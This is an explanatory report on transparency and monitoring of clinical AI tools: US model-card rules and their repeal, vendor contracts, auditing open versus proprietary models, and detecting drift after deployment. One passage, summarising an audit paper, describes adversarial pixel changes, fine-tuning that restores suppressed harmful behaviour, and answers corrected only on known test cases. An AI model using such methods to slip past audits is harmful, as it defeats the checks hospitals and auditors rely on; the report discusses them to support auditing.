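| Group | Number | What the developer must describe |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed the tool, who funded it, and what its output means |
| Purpose | 4 | The intended use, patients, users and role in decisions |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid, and known risks and limits |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | Which patients the data covers, how well they represent the intended setting, and whether inputs include details such as race or age |
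| Fairness in development | 2 | Steps to make the output fair and reduce bias |
| Outside validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on other data, where, how and on which patients |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on the developer's data and on outside data, and any studies of patient outcomes |
| Monitoring | 4 | How often the developer rechecks validity and fairness, and any results from local data |
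| Updates | 2 | How often the tool changes, and how the developer corrects faults |

The descriptions had to be in plain language, but vendors could put them behind a link instead of on the main screen, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Vendors could also leave some entries empty. If nobody had validated a tool on outside data, the software only had to indicate that the information was unavailable. That notice is useful to a buyer, but the rule did not require anyone to run a test.

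### What a hospital can learn from a card

Suppose a small district hospital reads a card for a sepsis score. The vendor trained the model on 300,000 adult stays at two university hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.85 on other patients from the same two hospitals. No outside validation is available. The model does not use race, and the vendor reviews its performance once a year.

The hospital can learn a good deal from this card before running the software. Its own patients are probably less ill than those in the training data, so the score may overestimate their risk. The hospital should not use the score on children. It would also be among the first to test the model on new kinds of patients, which is a good reason to insist on a silent trial. The hospital could not have worked out most of this without the card, because its own records don't show which patients the vendor used for training.

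The performance entry is less helpful. If the hospital runs the score on its own patients and gets an AUROC of 0.75, the vendor can reply that the hospital defined sepsis differently, and may well be right. At Mass General Brigham, the same scores for the same patients gave AUROCs from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition. HTI-1 required vendors to disclose the tool's "validity" but did not specify which measure to use, how to decide who had the disease, or which alert threshold to test. A vendor could comply by giving only an AUROC, from which a hospital cannot work out how many false alerts its nurses will have to answer.

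The entry on inputs also had a gap. It covered demographic details, social circumstances and assessments of a patient's health, which all matter for detecting bias, but not drugs or doctors' orders. The first version of Epic's sepsis score used antibiotics as an input, a strong clue that the score might reflect what doctors were already doing instead of warning them. A vendor could have left antibiotics off the card and still met every requirement.

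Certification didn't establish that the entries were true. The software had to display the vendor's AUROC, but nobody recalculated it. A written figure is still useful because it gives the hospital a specific claim to test. It can also help hold the vendor to account, as when Texas acted against Pieces Technologies over an error rate the company had advertised.

### Tools without a card

HTI-1's definition of a predictive tool, quoted in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), includes any technology that supports decisions using relationships learned from training data. A simple logistic regression therefore needed a card, just as a neural network did.

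But the rule applied only to tools that the developers of certified records software supplied themselves. A tool from anyone else was exempt, even if its output reached clinicians through the certified record, according to Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024). A nurse could see two risk scores on the same screen, one with a card and one without. Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reports that ONC had proposed that the software show when information about other companies' tools was unavailable, but dropped the idea.

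Generative tools were mostly exempt as well. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI* predicted that the rule would cover language models only if a certified developer supplied them and they supported decisions. That would exclude any AI scribe sold by a separate company, and probably any that only drafts notes.

These exemptions made it harder to choose between products using the cards. A hospital comparing its records vendor's sepsis score with a rival company's might have a card for only one.

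For some of the exempt tools, such as image readers, the FDA publishes a summary when it authorises the device. Anyone can read these summaries, whereas HTI-1 only required vendors to show their cards to the software's users. For devices that take the 510(k) route, the company usually writes the summary itself. The summaries can leave out important information. Abulibdeh and colleagues relied on them to count trials, so they would have missed any trial that a summary didn't mention, as would a hospital relying on the same summary.

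### Why ONC withdrew the requirement

In December 2025, less than a year after the cards became compulsory, ONC (then known as ASTP/ONC) proposed to abolish them. It published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven. The proposal would have removed 34. ONC dropped many of those cuts but still abolished the cards.

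According to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026), vendors no longer have to display the attributes, keep them up to date, or follow the rule's requirements for managing the risks of their predictive tools. The deleted paragraphs also covered ordinary alerts based on written rules. Certified software had been required to show the sources of these alerts since 2012. GAO, the government's auditor, confirms in its report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, that HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. The proposal had scheduled the changes to decision support for the main date.

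ASTP/ONC's main argument was that nobody used the cards. The agency wrote in its proposal that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened an attribute. It also knew of no case in which a card had led a hospital to drop a poor model or test one on local data. It concluded that it had been wrong to expect hospitals to find the information valuable.

The agency also thought the expected savings had not appeared. When it introduced HTI-1, it had estimated that the rule could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, because hospitals would choose more sensitive models. By the end of 2025, it had found no research showing that the cards had improved how hospitals chose or used AI.

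Records vendors complained that they had to produce cards while other technology companies with similar tools did not. The agency agreed but said it lacked the legal power to treat all of these companies alike. It added that complying discouraged innovation. President Trump had also revoked the Biden administration's executive orders on AI, which HTI-1 had cited, and told agencies to review what they had done under one of them. The California Department of Justice (2026) objected that an executive order does not by itself justify changing a regulation. The agency had in any case proposed the attributes more than six months before President Biden signed the main order.

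ONC estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. According to Pennic, this is the present value of saving about $108 million a year indefinitely. The estimate covers the whole rule, so it does not show how much the cards cost.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that ONC also argued in the final rule that the safety of algorithms falls under the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. This is the weakest of ONC's reasons, because many decision tools in health records never go through FDA review, and the rule against discrimination doesn't require anyone to show that a sepsis alert works.

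### Did anyone read the cards?

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of those who commented on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some argued that the agency was considering the wrong readers. The committee that decides whether to buy a model has time to study its training data, even if a nurse on a night shift does not. The hospital's safety team can use the card later to compare what the vendor promised with what the tool did.

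*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026), a small Dutch study, supports this view of who needs the information. It reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on a tool's output, while the experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians largely left trust and accountability to institutions. Sixteen interviews in the Netherlands can't show what American hospitals did with their cards, but they suggest that ONC should have expected few clinicians to read them at the bedside.

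Neither side reported how often people opened the cards or how many entries vendors had filled in, which would have been the most useful evidence. ONC's statement that clinicians lacked the time to read the cards came from vendors. ONC cited a letter from their trade association, the EHR Association, whose members had to write the cards. The association (2026) later said it was pleased with several of the changes in HTI-5, though its statement doesn't mention the cards. Vendors could probably have counted the openings from their software's logs, and ONC could have asked for those counts before it decided.

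The evidence from California that hospitals wanted the information is also indirect. In 2022, the state's attorney general began an inquiry into how hospitals deal with racial bias in the decision tools they buy. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was unbiased, and that vendors treated important information as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data without checking whether this reduced bias. Because the inquiry began before the cards existed, it is stronger evidence that hospitals lacked information than that the cards help them.

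California also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated transparency as important. People who join such a coalition are likely to say so, and they can value transparency without reading a model card. CHAI had also put its own model cards to use in 36 health systems, which shows real demand more clearly than the survey does. But ONC could use the same fact to argue that hospitals can get cards without a federal rule.

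Epic's customers provide a little evidence for ONC's position. In August 2025, eight months after the cards became compulsory, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of the sepsis score, although the second is more accurate. Better information had evidently not been enough to make them switch, though they may have had other reasons to wait, such as the work of training the second version on local records.

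On balance, ONC showed that the cards' benefits were unproven, but it did not show that the cards were useless. One year was too short to judge savings the agency had expected over ten years. California's suggestion to revise the cards instead of abolishing them would have better addressed the faults the agency described. A revised rule could have required fewer entries and a more exact account of performance.

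Hospitals also lose information they need to meet a legal duty of their own. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires them to make reasonable efforts to find out which decision tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. The card gave hospitals much of this information without a test. From 28 December, they will still have the duty but will have to ask each vendor for the information.

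### Putting disclosure in the contract

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to require them again with every update. One free template, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, updates a label that Duke made for its own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch. Anyone may adapt the new version, even commercially. Hospitals can also start from a vendor disclosure framework from the Health AI Partnership or an April 2026 guide from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body.

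A hospital can also use a contract to require more than HTI-1 did. The terms below would help it avoid the problems researchers found with Epic's sepsis score.

| What the hospital needs | Possible contract term |
|---|---|
| To know what the vendor counted as sepsis | A definition exact enough to apply to the hospital's own records |
| To estimate the number of false alerts | Sensitivity, positive predictive value and prevalence at each recommended threshold |
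| To know whether the tool warns early enough | Results that count only scores from before clinicians' first relevant order |
| To judge how precise the figures are | The number of patients and cases in the vendor's test, including those in small groups |
| To know whether the figures still apply | Notice before each update, with the same tests repeated on the new version |
| To check the figures itself | Permission to run the tool on past patients and publish the results |

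The last term matters most, because the others only produce more statements from the vendor.

A contract can also set a consequence for a false claim. Suppose a vendor states that its score catches 60% of sepsis cases at a given threshold. The hospital agrees to run a silent trial until 100 patients have developed sepsis, by the vendor's definition, and may cancel without a fee if the score catches fewer than 50 of them. If the claim is true for that hospital's patients, the vendor has less than a 1 in 50 chance of losing the sale by bad luck. If the score really catches only 33%, as the first version of Epic's did at Michigan, the hospital will almost certainly be able to cancel. HTI-1 included no such test for the figures on a card.

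The disadvantage is that each hospital has to negotiate for itself. Under HTI-1, every customer of a certified vendor got the same entries, whereas a small hospital negotiating alone may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. This matters because, according to California, nearly all general hospitals outside the federal system and about three-quarters of office-based doctors use certified software.

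Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record how often staff override an AI's output. Its example, a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve payment for treatments, concerns coverage rather than clinical care. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinical staff reviewed them. The reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The public learned this only because the government had kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had sued to obtain them.

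## What can be checked in open models but not in proprietary ones?

A hospital with access to a model can check what the vendor has disclosed about it. How much the hospital can check depends on what the developer has released. "Open" sometimes means only the weights (the learned parameters) and sometimes the code and training data as well.

### Four levels of access

| What the tester has | Tests this adds |
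|---|---|
| Outputs only, from normal use | Compare past scores with what happened to the patients |
| Unlimited queries | Replay old records; change one input at a time |
| Weights | Examine the model's internals; train it further; keep an exact copy |
| Code and training data | Retrain the model without a suspect feature; search the training data for test questions |

Each row assumes the ones above it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that the second row should be the minimum for any audit. A tester can query an AI system repeatedly and see from its answers how the system itself behaves.

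*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 language models, some proprietary and some open-weight, using only queries. The queries described patients in pain and varied only the patient's race and sex, which were either stated or implied by a name. In the larger of the paper's two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a difference after correction for the number of tests. The result is more certain for pain ratings than for opioids, where the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

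Such a test needs a baseline, because language models sometimes change their answers even when the question stays the same. Young and Matthews cite a clinical AI agent that did so in 8.7% of repeated pairs overall, and in 17.9% when the decision was about caution with controlled drugs. If a fifth of these controlled-drug decisions changed when the tester changed the patient's race, most of the changes could be noise.

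Retraining a model without one of its inputs shows how well it can predict without that input, which queries can't show. For example, the first version of Epic's sepsis score used antibiotics as an input. A tester who can query such a score can delete the antibiotics from old records and see how far the scores fall. But the developer fitted the rest of the model with antibiotics included, so the fall doesn't show how well a model trained without them would predict.

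*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which favours open release, acknowledges that nobody can reproduce a model's training from its weights without the data and code. OLMo is one language model that comes with both, and *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) chose it for its "complete transparency".

Testers with access to the training data can also check whether a model was trained on the test questions. Without that access, they have to write new questions. Young and Matthews kept six of their cases unpublished until the models had answered them, although the cases described textbook illnesses.

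### The audit of a care-management score

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), the best-known audit of a commercial clinical score, did not use the model's weights or query the model. The paper examined a score that helps health systems choose patients for care-management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

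The researchers had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They also had the insurance claims used to calculate the scores, and the patients' diagnoses, laboratory results, blood pressure and later costs. The software did not use race as an input. Unusually, the researchers knew that the manufacturer had trained it to predict a patient's total medical costs.

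They tested whether patients with the same score had the same outcomes on average, whatever their race:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Here R is the score and Y is the outcome. The two sides were roughly equal when Y was cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But the two sides differed when Y was illness. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients at any given score.

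Both results hold because the health system spent about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to care and lower trust in doctors are among the likely reasons for the lower spending.

To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients near the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors also influenced who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the gap. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

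The researchers then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Model trained to predict | Black patients in the group | Share of all patients' costs |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

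Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, and the model still picked out people with high costs.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing this analysis, and the manufacturer then repeated it on 3,695,943 patients of its own. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training method, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This result came from stored data, and in 2019 they were still working to put the change into the product.

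Any hospital that used the score could have found the gap in its own records. The weights would have added little, since they would have shown that the model predicted costs well and did not use race. A routine validity check might not have helped either. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that cost would have passed such a check as a reliable, well-measured quantity. To explain the gap, the researchers needed to know what the model was trained to predict, which a vendor can state in one line of a contract. Obermeyer and colleagues write that without such information, outsiders can only guess at the cause of a disparity.

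### What an auditor misses with queries alone

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs will miss too much. One reason is that nobody can test every possible X-ray or page of notes, so auditors have to guess which ones might make the model fail.

Auditors who have a model's weights can get the gradient for every pixel of an image in one calculation, whereas auditors who can only query the model might have to change the pixels one at a time. They can then use these gradients to find the smallest alteration that reverses the diagnosis. Auditors with the weights can also look for human-readable features inside the network and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a few new examples. Fine-tuning can bring back harmful behaviour that the developer suppressed but did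 not remove.

Query results can also mislead. If a product filters its model's answers, an auditor can't tell whether the model is sound or the filter is hiding its faults. A developer who knows the test cases can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the training data, the code and the results of the developer's own tests. The care-management audit supports this request better than it supports access to the weights. Much of their evidence for access to weights comes from people trying to make a model misbehave, while the clinical scores that failed in hospitals mostly had unsuitable targets, definitions or thresholds. For a risk score, a hospital would therefore do better to ask first for unlimited queries and a full account of the training. The case for access to weights is stronger with a generative tool,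 because nobody can list in advance everything clinicians will type into it.

Vendors worry that this much access would expose their trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can examine a model without taking a copy. The developer could run the auditors' tests on its own computers, or let them work in a secure room at its offices, as nuclear inspectors do on site. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules could also bind them, as they already bind financial auditors. Remote testing is the hardest of these to arrange, because some results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. These safeguards address most of the secrecy concern, but only auditors the developer admits can check the model, whereas anyone can check an open-weight one.

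### Keeping the version that was tested

A hospital can store an open-weight model and run the same version for years. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that a known version of an open-weight model is fixed by definition. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can change it after a hospital has tested it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes "version drift", in which the provider delivers the same model differently, from "product drift", in which the provider replaces or removes the model. In both cases the name can stay the same, and the model's responses include no notice of the change.

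The clearest examples of a proprietary model's results changing over time come from outside medicine. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment run on one dated version of GPT-4o eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. The effect seen in May was absent from every June run. The researchers inferred that the model had been updated without notice, which seems likely, but they had no confirmation from OpenAI. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models on the same tasks for 18 months and found that their error changed sharply within a day in November 2024, when OpenAI changed the model behind the service.

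Providers also retire models. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) cites a review of more than 4,600 medical studies in which about 66% of the models tested were OpenAI's. Once OpenAI withdraws a version, nobody outside the company can repeat a study of it.

A hospital can check a hosted model for unannounced changes by sending it the same test cases every week. By the rule of three, 300 cases have about a 95% chance of revealing an update that alters 1% of answers. But the model's answers may also vary without an update, which could hide a change that small, so the hospital would have to measure this variation first. If the hospital detected a change, it couldn't restore the old version.

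A hospital that freezes a model's weights also has to freeze the prompt, the settings and the software that runs the model, because these affect the output too. In Young and Matthews's tests, the share of responses that gave a White man the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models and settings, including whether a model reasoned before answering. The hospital also has to decide when to allow updates, because a frozen model gets no fixes.

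### An open platform in six hospitals

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that manages versions in this way for image readers. Six Canadian hospitals and research centres have installed it on their own computers. PACS-AI fetches scans from the archive, runs the chosen models and displays the results in a viewer that clinicians already know. It logs which version produced each result. Staff can run silent trials and return to an earlier version if performance falls.

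At the Montreal Heart Institute, three models that read X-ray videos of the heart's arteries processed 413 examinations between 6 June and 22 July 2026. They completed 515 of 607 jobs, and the other 92 all failed because the examination contained no pictures of the type the model needed. The platform records a reason for each failure, so staff could tell a missing picture from a faulty model. Over 13 weeks, clinicians rated about 15% of the reports, and 78.1% of their ratings were positive. This isn't an accuracy rate, because clinicians looked more often at cases that the software had flagged or that seemed inconsistent.

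Kadoury and colleagues also checked every model on the platform. The heart ultrasound models lacked files they needed to run, and another model's label named the wrong type of scan. None of these had reached clinicians. The findings show why a hospital shouldn't assume that a published model is complete. The evidence on the platform is limited, since its builders wrote the report, which gives no patient outcomes. Only the heart institutes in Montreal and Ottawa use PACS-AI on current patients in the way described, while the other four mainly analyse old scans.

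### How good are open-weight models?

Being able to check an open model is of little use if it performs much worse than a proprietary one. Four comparisons from August and September 2026 suggest that open-weight language models are close to proprietary ones on some clinical tasks and behind on others.

*Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) tested ten models on listing the diagnoses in invented patients' records. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on decisions from American cancer guidelines. *KlinikeBench* (2026) passes a model on a case only if it makes the right diagnosis, takes every necessary action and asks every essential question. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on labelling the age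 of any bleeding described in brain scan reports. The F1 scores in the table account for both missed and false findings, and a perfect score is 1.

| Test | Proprietary model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Listing diagnoses (Park and colleagues), F1 | GPT 5.3: 0.703 | Kimi 2.5: 0.732 |
| Cancer guidelines (Zhang and colleagues), correct | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 37.2% | GLM-5.1: 32.5% |
| Full cases (*KlinikeBench*), passed | Claude Opus 5.5: 28.8% | Kimi-K2.6: 23.4% |
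| Labelling reports (Mansuri and colleagues), F1 | GPT-4o: 0.850 | Gemma 3, fine-tuned: 0.845 |

Whether a model is open or proprietary is a poor guide to its quality. On the cancer guidelines, GPT-5.5 did about as well as four open-weight models, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 15.8%. On *KlinikeBench*, the open-weight DeepSeek-v4-pro passed only 8.1% of cases. GPT 5.3 had the best average rank across all the tasks in Park and colleagues' test, just ahead of Kimi. A weakness of that test is that the researchers built the patients from public exam questions, which may have been in the models' training data. All four comparisons also predate the proprietary models released in autumn 2026, so the gap may now be wider.

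The leading open-weight models are also hard for a hospital to run. Kimi 2.5 has a trillion parameters, so even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need about 500 gigabytes of memory, ten times the minimum for PACS-AI. A hospital could rent access to someone else's copy, as Zhang and colleagues did for all their models, but it would then depend on a provider again. Smaller models need less memory, and *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) found that the largest open models it tested did not have consistently fewer safety failures than models less than a tenth of their size.

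A small model may be enough for a narrow task. The Gemma model in Mansuri and colleagues' study fits on one consumer graphics card. It scored only 0.667 before fine-tuning, but it matched GPT-4o after training on 2,000 reports that GPT-4o had labelled. The test used 100 reports, with only five or six examples each of two of the four types of bleeding, and GPT-4o is no longer a leading model. Still, a hospital could keep a fixed version of this model and compare its output with labels from the hospital's own radiologists.

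### The case for proprietary systems

With a proprietary product, a named company is responsible for updates and faults. Texas could pursue Pieces Technologies when it doubted the company's advertised error rate. The maker of the care-management score could test a repair on 3.7 million patients, far more than one hospital has. A hospital that downloads and fine-tunes a model may have nobody else to turn to, and Kadoury and colleagues warn that a hospital running open software in-house still has all its obligations on privacy, security, ethics and regulation. But a company can also sell support for an open-weight model and take responsibility for each version, while letting customers keep an old one. It might reasonably refuse responsibility for a version that the hospital had altered.

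Secrecy also protects investment. Expert labels and clinical trials are expensive, and a company may not recover the cost if rivals can copy the finished model. This is a good argument against forcing companies to publish their weights, but a weak one against supervised audits. It is weaker still against telling customers what a model was trained to predict, because that information would help a rival very little.

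Publishing the weights of a model trained on medical records can put patients' privacy at risk. The model may have memorised parts of those records, and anyone with a copy can search it for them for as long as they like. The developer can't recall the copies, whereas the provider of a hosted model can restrict queries and repair a leak.

Hosted models carry a different risk because the hospital usually has to send patient data to the provider. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* says that running an open-weight model inside the hospital reduces this risk and is "intrinsically compliant" with privacy rules. The second claim is too strong, since a hospital can mishandle data on its own computers. But a hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its records can at least keep the resulting weights private.

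Developers who want to publish their weights could train on invented records instead, though the resulting model may be less accurate. When Mansuri and colleagues trained Gemma on 2,000 invented reports, it scored 0.645, no better than before.

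## Can harm and declining performance be detected after deployment?

A hospital that stores a fixed version of a model avoids unannounced updates, but the hospital still changes. A new scanner, a different mix of patients or a new way of writing notes can make an unchanged model less accurate. Such changes over time in patients, practice, data or software are called drift. Post-deployment monitoring means measuring a tool's performance and harms while it is in use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool afterwards. Some of the hospitals may have had such oversight without writing about it.

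### What to record and when to look

A hospital can work out afterwards what the software did only if it kept a log. For every output, the log should record the data the software received, the result, the model version, the alert threshold, and whether the clinician followed or overrode the advice. Suppose a laboratory switches from reporting lactate in milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, so that every value falls by a factor of about nine. A sepsis score designed for the old units will then make very sick patients appear healthy. The logged inputs would show the change within a day. Without them, the hospital might notice weeks later that the score had been missing cases and still not know why.

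| What the hospital watches | When it can look | What it still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | The same day | Whether the outputs are right |
| Overrides and complaints | Within days | Whether the clinician or the tool was right |
| Patients' outcomes | After days, months or years | What would have happened without the tool |

A record of versions matters most when a vendor releases updates under a change control plan, because it lets the hospital compare figures from the weeks before and after each update. The hospital also has to decide in advance how much each figure may change before someone acts, and who will act.

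### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

Even a simple count of alerts can be informative. In spring 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts from Epic's sepsis score. The hospital paused the alerts in April, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the complaints with records from four health systems, including Michigan's. They set the alert threshold at a score of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

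| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the rise from 9% to 21% occurred because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have come from only 14% of the remaining patients. The cancellations also can't explain the 410 additional alerts a day.

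The study did not measure whether the score had become less accurate. Many patients with COVID-19 were deteriorating, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues point out that even correct alerts may have been of little use, because hospitals had built their response around bacterial sepsis. Michigan's pause was still defensible, since nurses who get too many alerts may stop responding to any of them.

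### Do drift detectors catch real losses of performance?

A drift detector is a statistical test that compares recent data with older data. It doesn't require data on which patients turned out to be ill, so a hospital can run it long before those outcomes are available. But it detects any large enough change, including a harmless one.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of several data drift detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. One detector compressed each image into a short list of numbers and compared the lists. Another compared the outputs of a model that looked for 14 conditions, and a third combined the two methods. The combined detector detected the first wave of COVID-19 after a delay, but the model's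 average AUROC hardly changed.

If it is read as a warning of lost accuracy, that was a false alarm, at least judging by the average. Kore and colleagues instead treat it as a reason to retest the model, partly because an average over 14 conditions can hide a loss on one of them. When they varied the mix of hospital sites in the data, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, but some measures for single conditions changed more.

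The detectors were also more sensitive to some changes than others. The combined detector picked up a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but patients aged 65 or over had to increase by 30% before it responded, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. It never detected an increase in male patients in samples of 500 images, and even with 4,000 images it needed a 40% increase. A small hospital might take months to produce 4,000 chest X-rays, and by then the change could have harmed many patients.

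Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, showed how a detector can raise an alarm over nothing. Their image classifiers turn each X-ray into a list of 1,024 numbers, h, and a final layer combines these into a small set of scores:

z = Wh + b

Here W holds the layer's weights and b its constants. Any change δ to h for which Wδ = 0 leaves every score in z unchanged. Because h contains 1,024 numbers and z only a few scores, h can change in more than a thousand independent directions without affecting the scores. The researchers made six such changes. A detector monitoring h raised an alarm for all six, while one monitoring the scores raised none.

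They then degraded 2,000 X-rays in 30 ways, for example by blurring, rotating or darkening them. The detector on h raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the detector on the scores in 52%. Badea and colleagues also checked which signals predicted real damage, measured by the Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the truth). The best predictor was simply the shift in the average predicted probability. Signals based on h did no better than assuming the same average loss in every test. But when they measured damage by AUROC instead, a signal based on h was the best predictor.

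The experiment was limited because neither classifier reached the average AUROC of 0.75 that the researchers had set as a minimum for these images, and because blurring an image with software is not the same as a scanner wearing out. Still, both studies suggest that a drift alarm is a good reason to have radiologists read a few hundred recent scans and measure the model's accuracy, but a poor reason by itself to switch the model off. Regular checks are still needed when the detector raises no alarm.

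### A control chart for alerts

Once outcomes arrive, the hospital can count how many alerts were correct. That number varies by chance from month to month. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, helps to separate chance from real change by drawing limits around the usual figure. If a share p of alerts is usually correct and the tool raises n alerts a month, the standard limits are

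p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

The square root is the standard deviation, or sigma, of the monthly share. With 200 alerts a month and 30% correct, sigma is about 3.2 percentage points, so the lower limit is about 20%. The hospital usually has about 60 correct alerts a month and would investigate after any month with 40 or fewer.

| True share of correct alerts | Chance of an alarm in any month | Average wait for an alarm |
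|---|---|---|
| 30% (no change) | About 0.1% | Decades |
| 25% | About 6% | 17 months |
| 20% | About 54% | 2 months |
| 15% | About 98% | 1 month |

The chart detects a collapse quickly, but a fall to 25% will usually go undetected for more than a year. In 17 months, staff would answer 3,400 alerts, and about 170 fewer of them would be correct than expected.

More data helps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 25% in a single test, the hospital needs

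n = (1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70) + 0.84 × √(0.25 × 0.75))² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 640 alerts,

which is a little over three months' worth. This calculation uses narrower limits, at 1.96 sigma. With limits at three sigma, the hospital would need about 1,210 alerts, or six months' worth. But narrower limits bring more false alarms. A monthly chart with a lower limit at 1.96 sigma gives a false alarm about once in 40 months. That is tolerable for one tool, but a hospital with 30 such charts would have about nine false alarms a year to investigate.

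A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at finding small, lasting declines because it carries each month's shortfall forward. In this example, the hospital starts at zero and each month adds 55 minus the number of correct alerts, resetting the total to zero if it becomes negative. The total stays near zero at 60 correct alerts a month but grows by about five a month at 50. If the hospital investigates when the total reaches 20, it will detect the fall to 25% after about five months on average, and false alarms will still be decades apart.

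Both methods work less well for tools whose alerts are seldom right. In the test by Tuttle and colleagues, only 14.5% of patients flagged by Epic's second sepsis model had sepsis. With 200 alerts a month, the three-sigma lower limit would be about 7%, so the model's positive predictive value could fall by half before a typical month came close to the limit.

The starting figure may be wrong as well. If the hospital got its 30% from 200 alerts in a silent trial, the true share could have been from about 24% to 37%, so an apparent fall to 25% might not be a real one. The condition may also have become rarer. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, and a fault in the model is only one possible cause.

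### When successful treatment makes a model look worse

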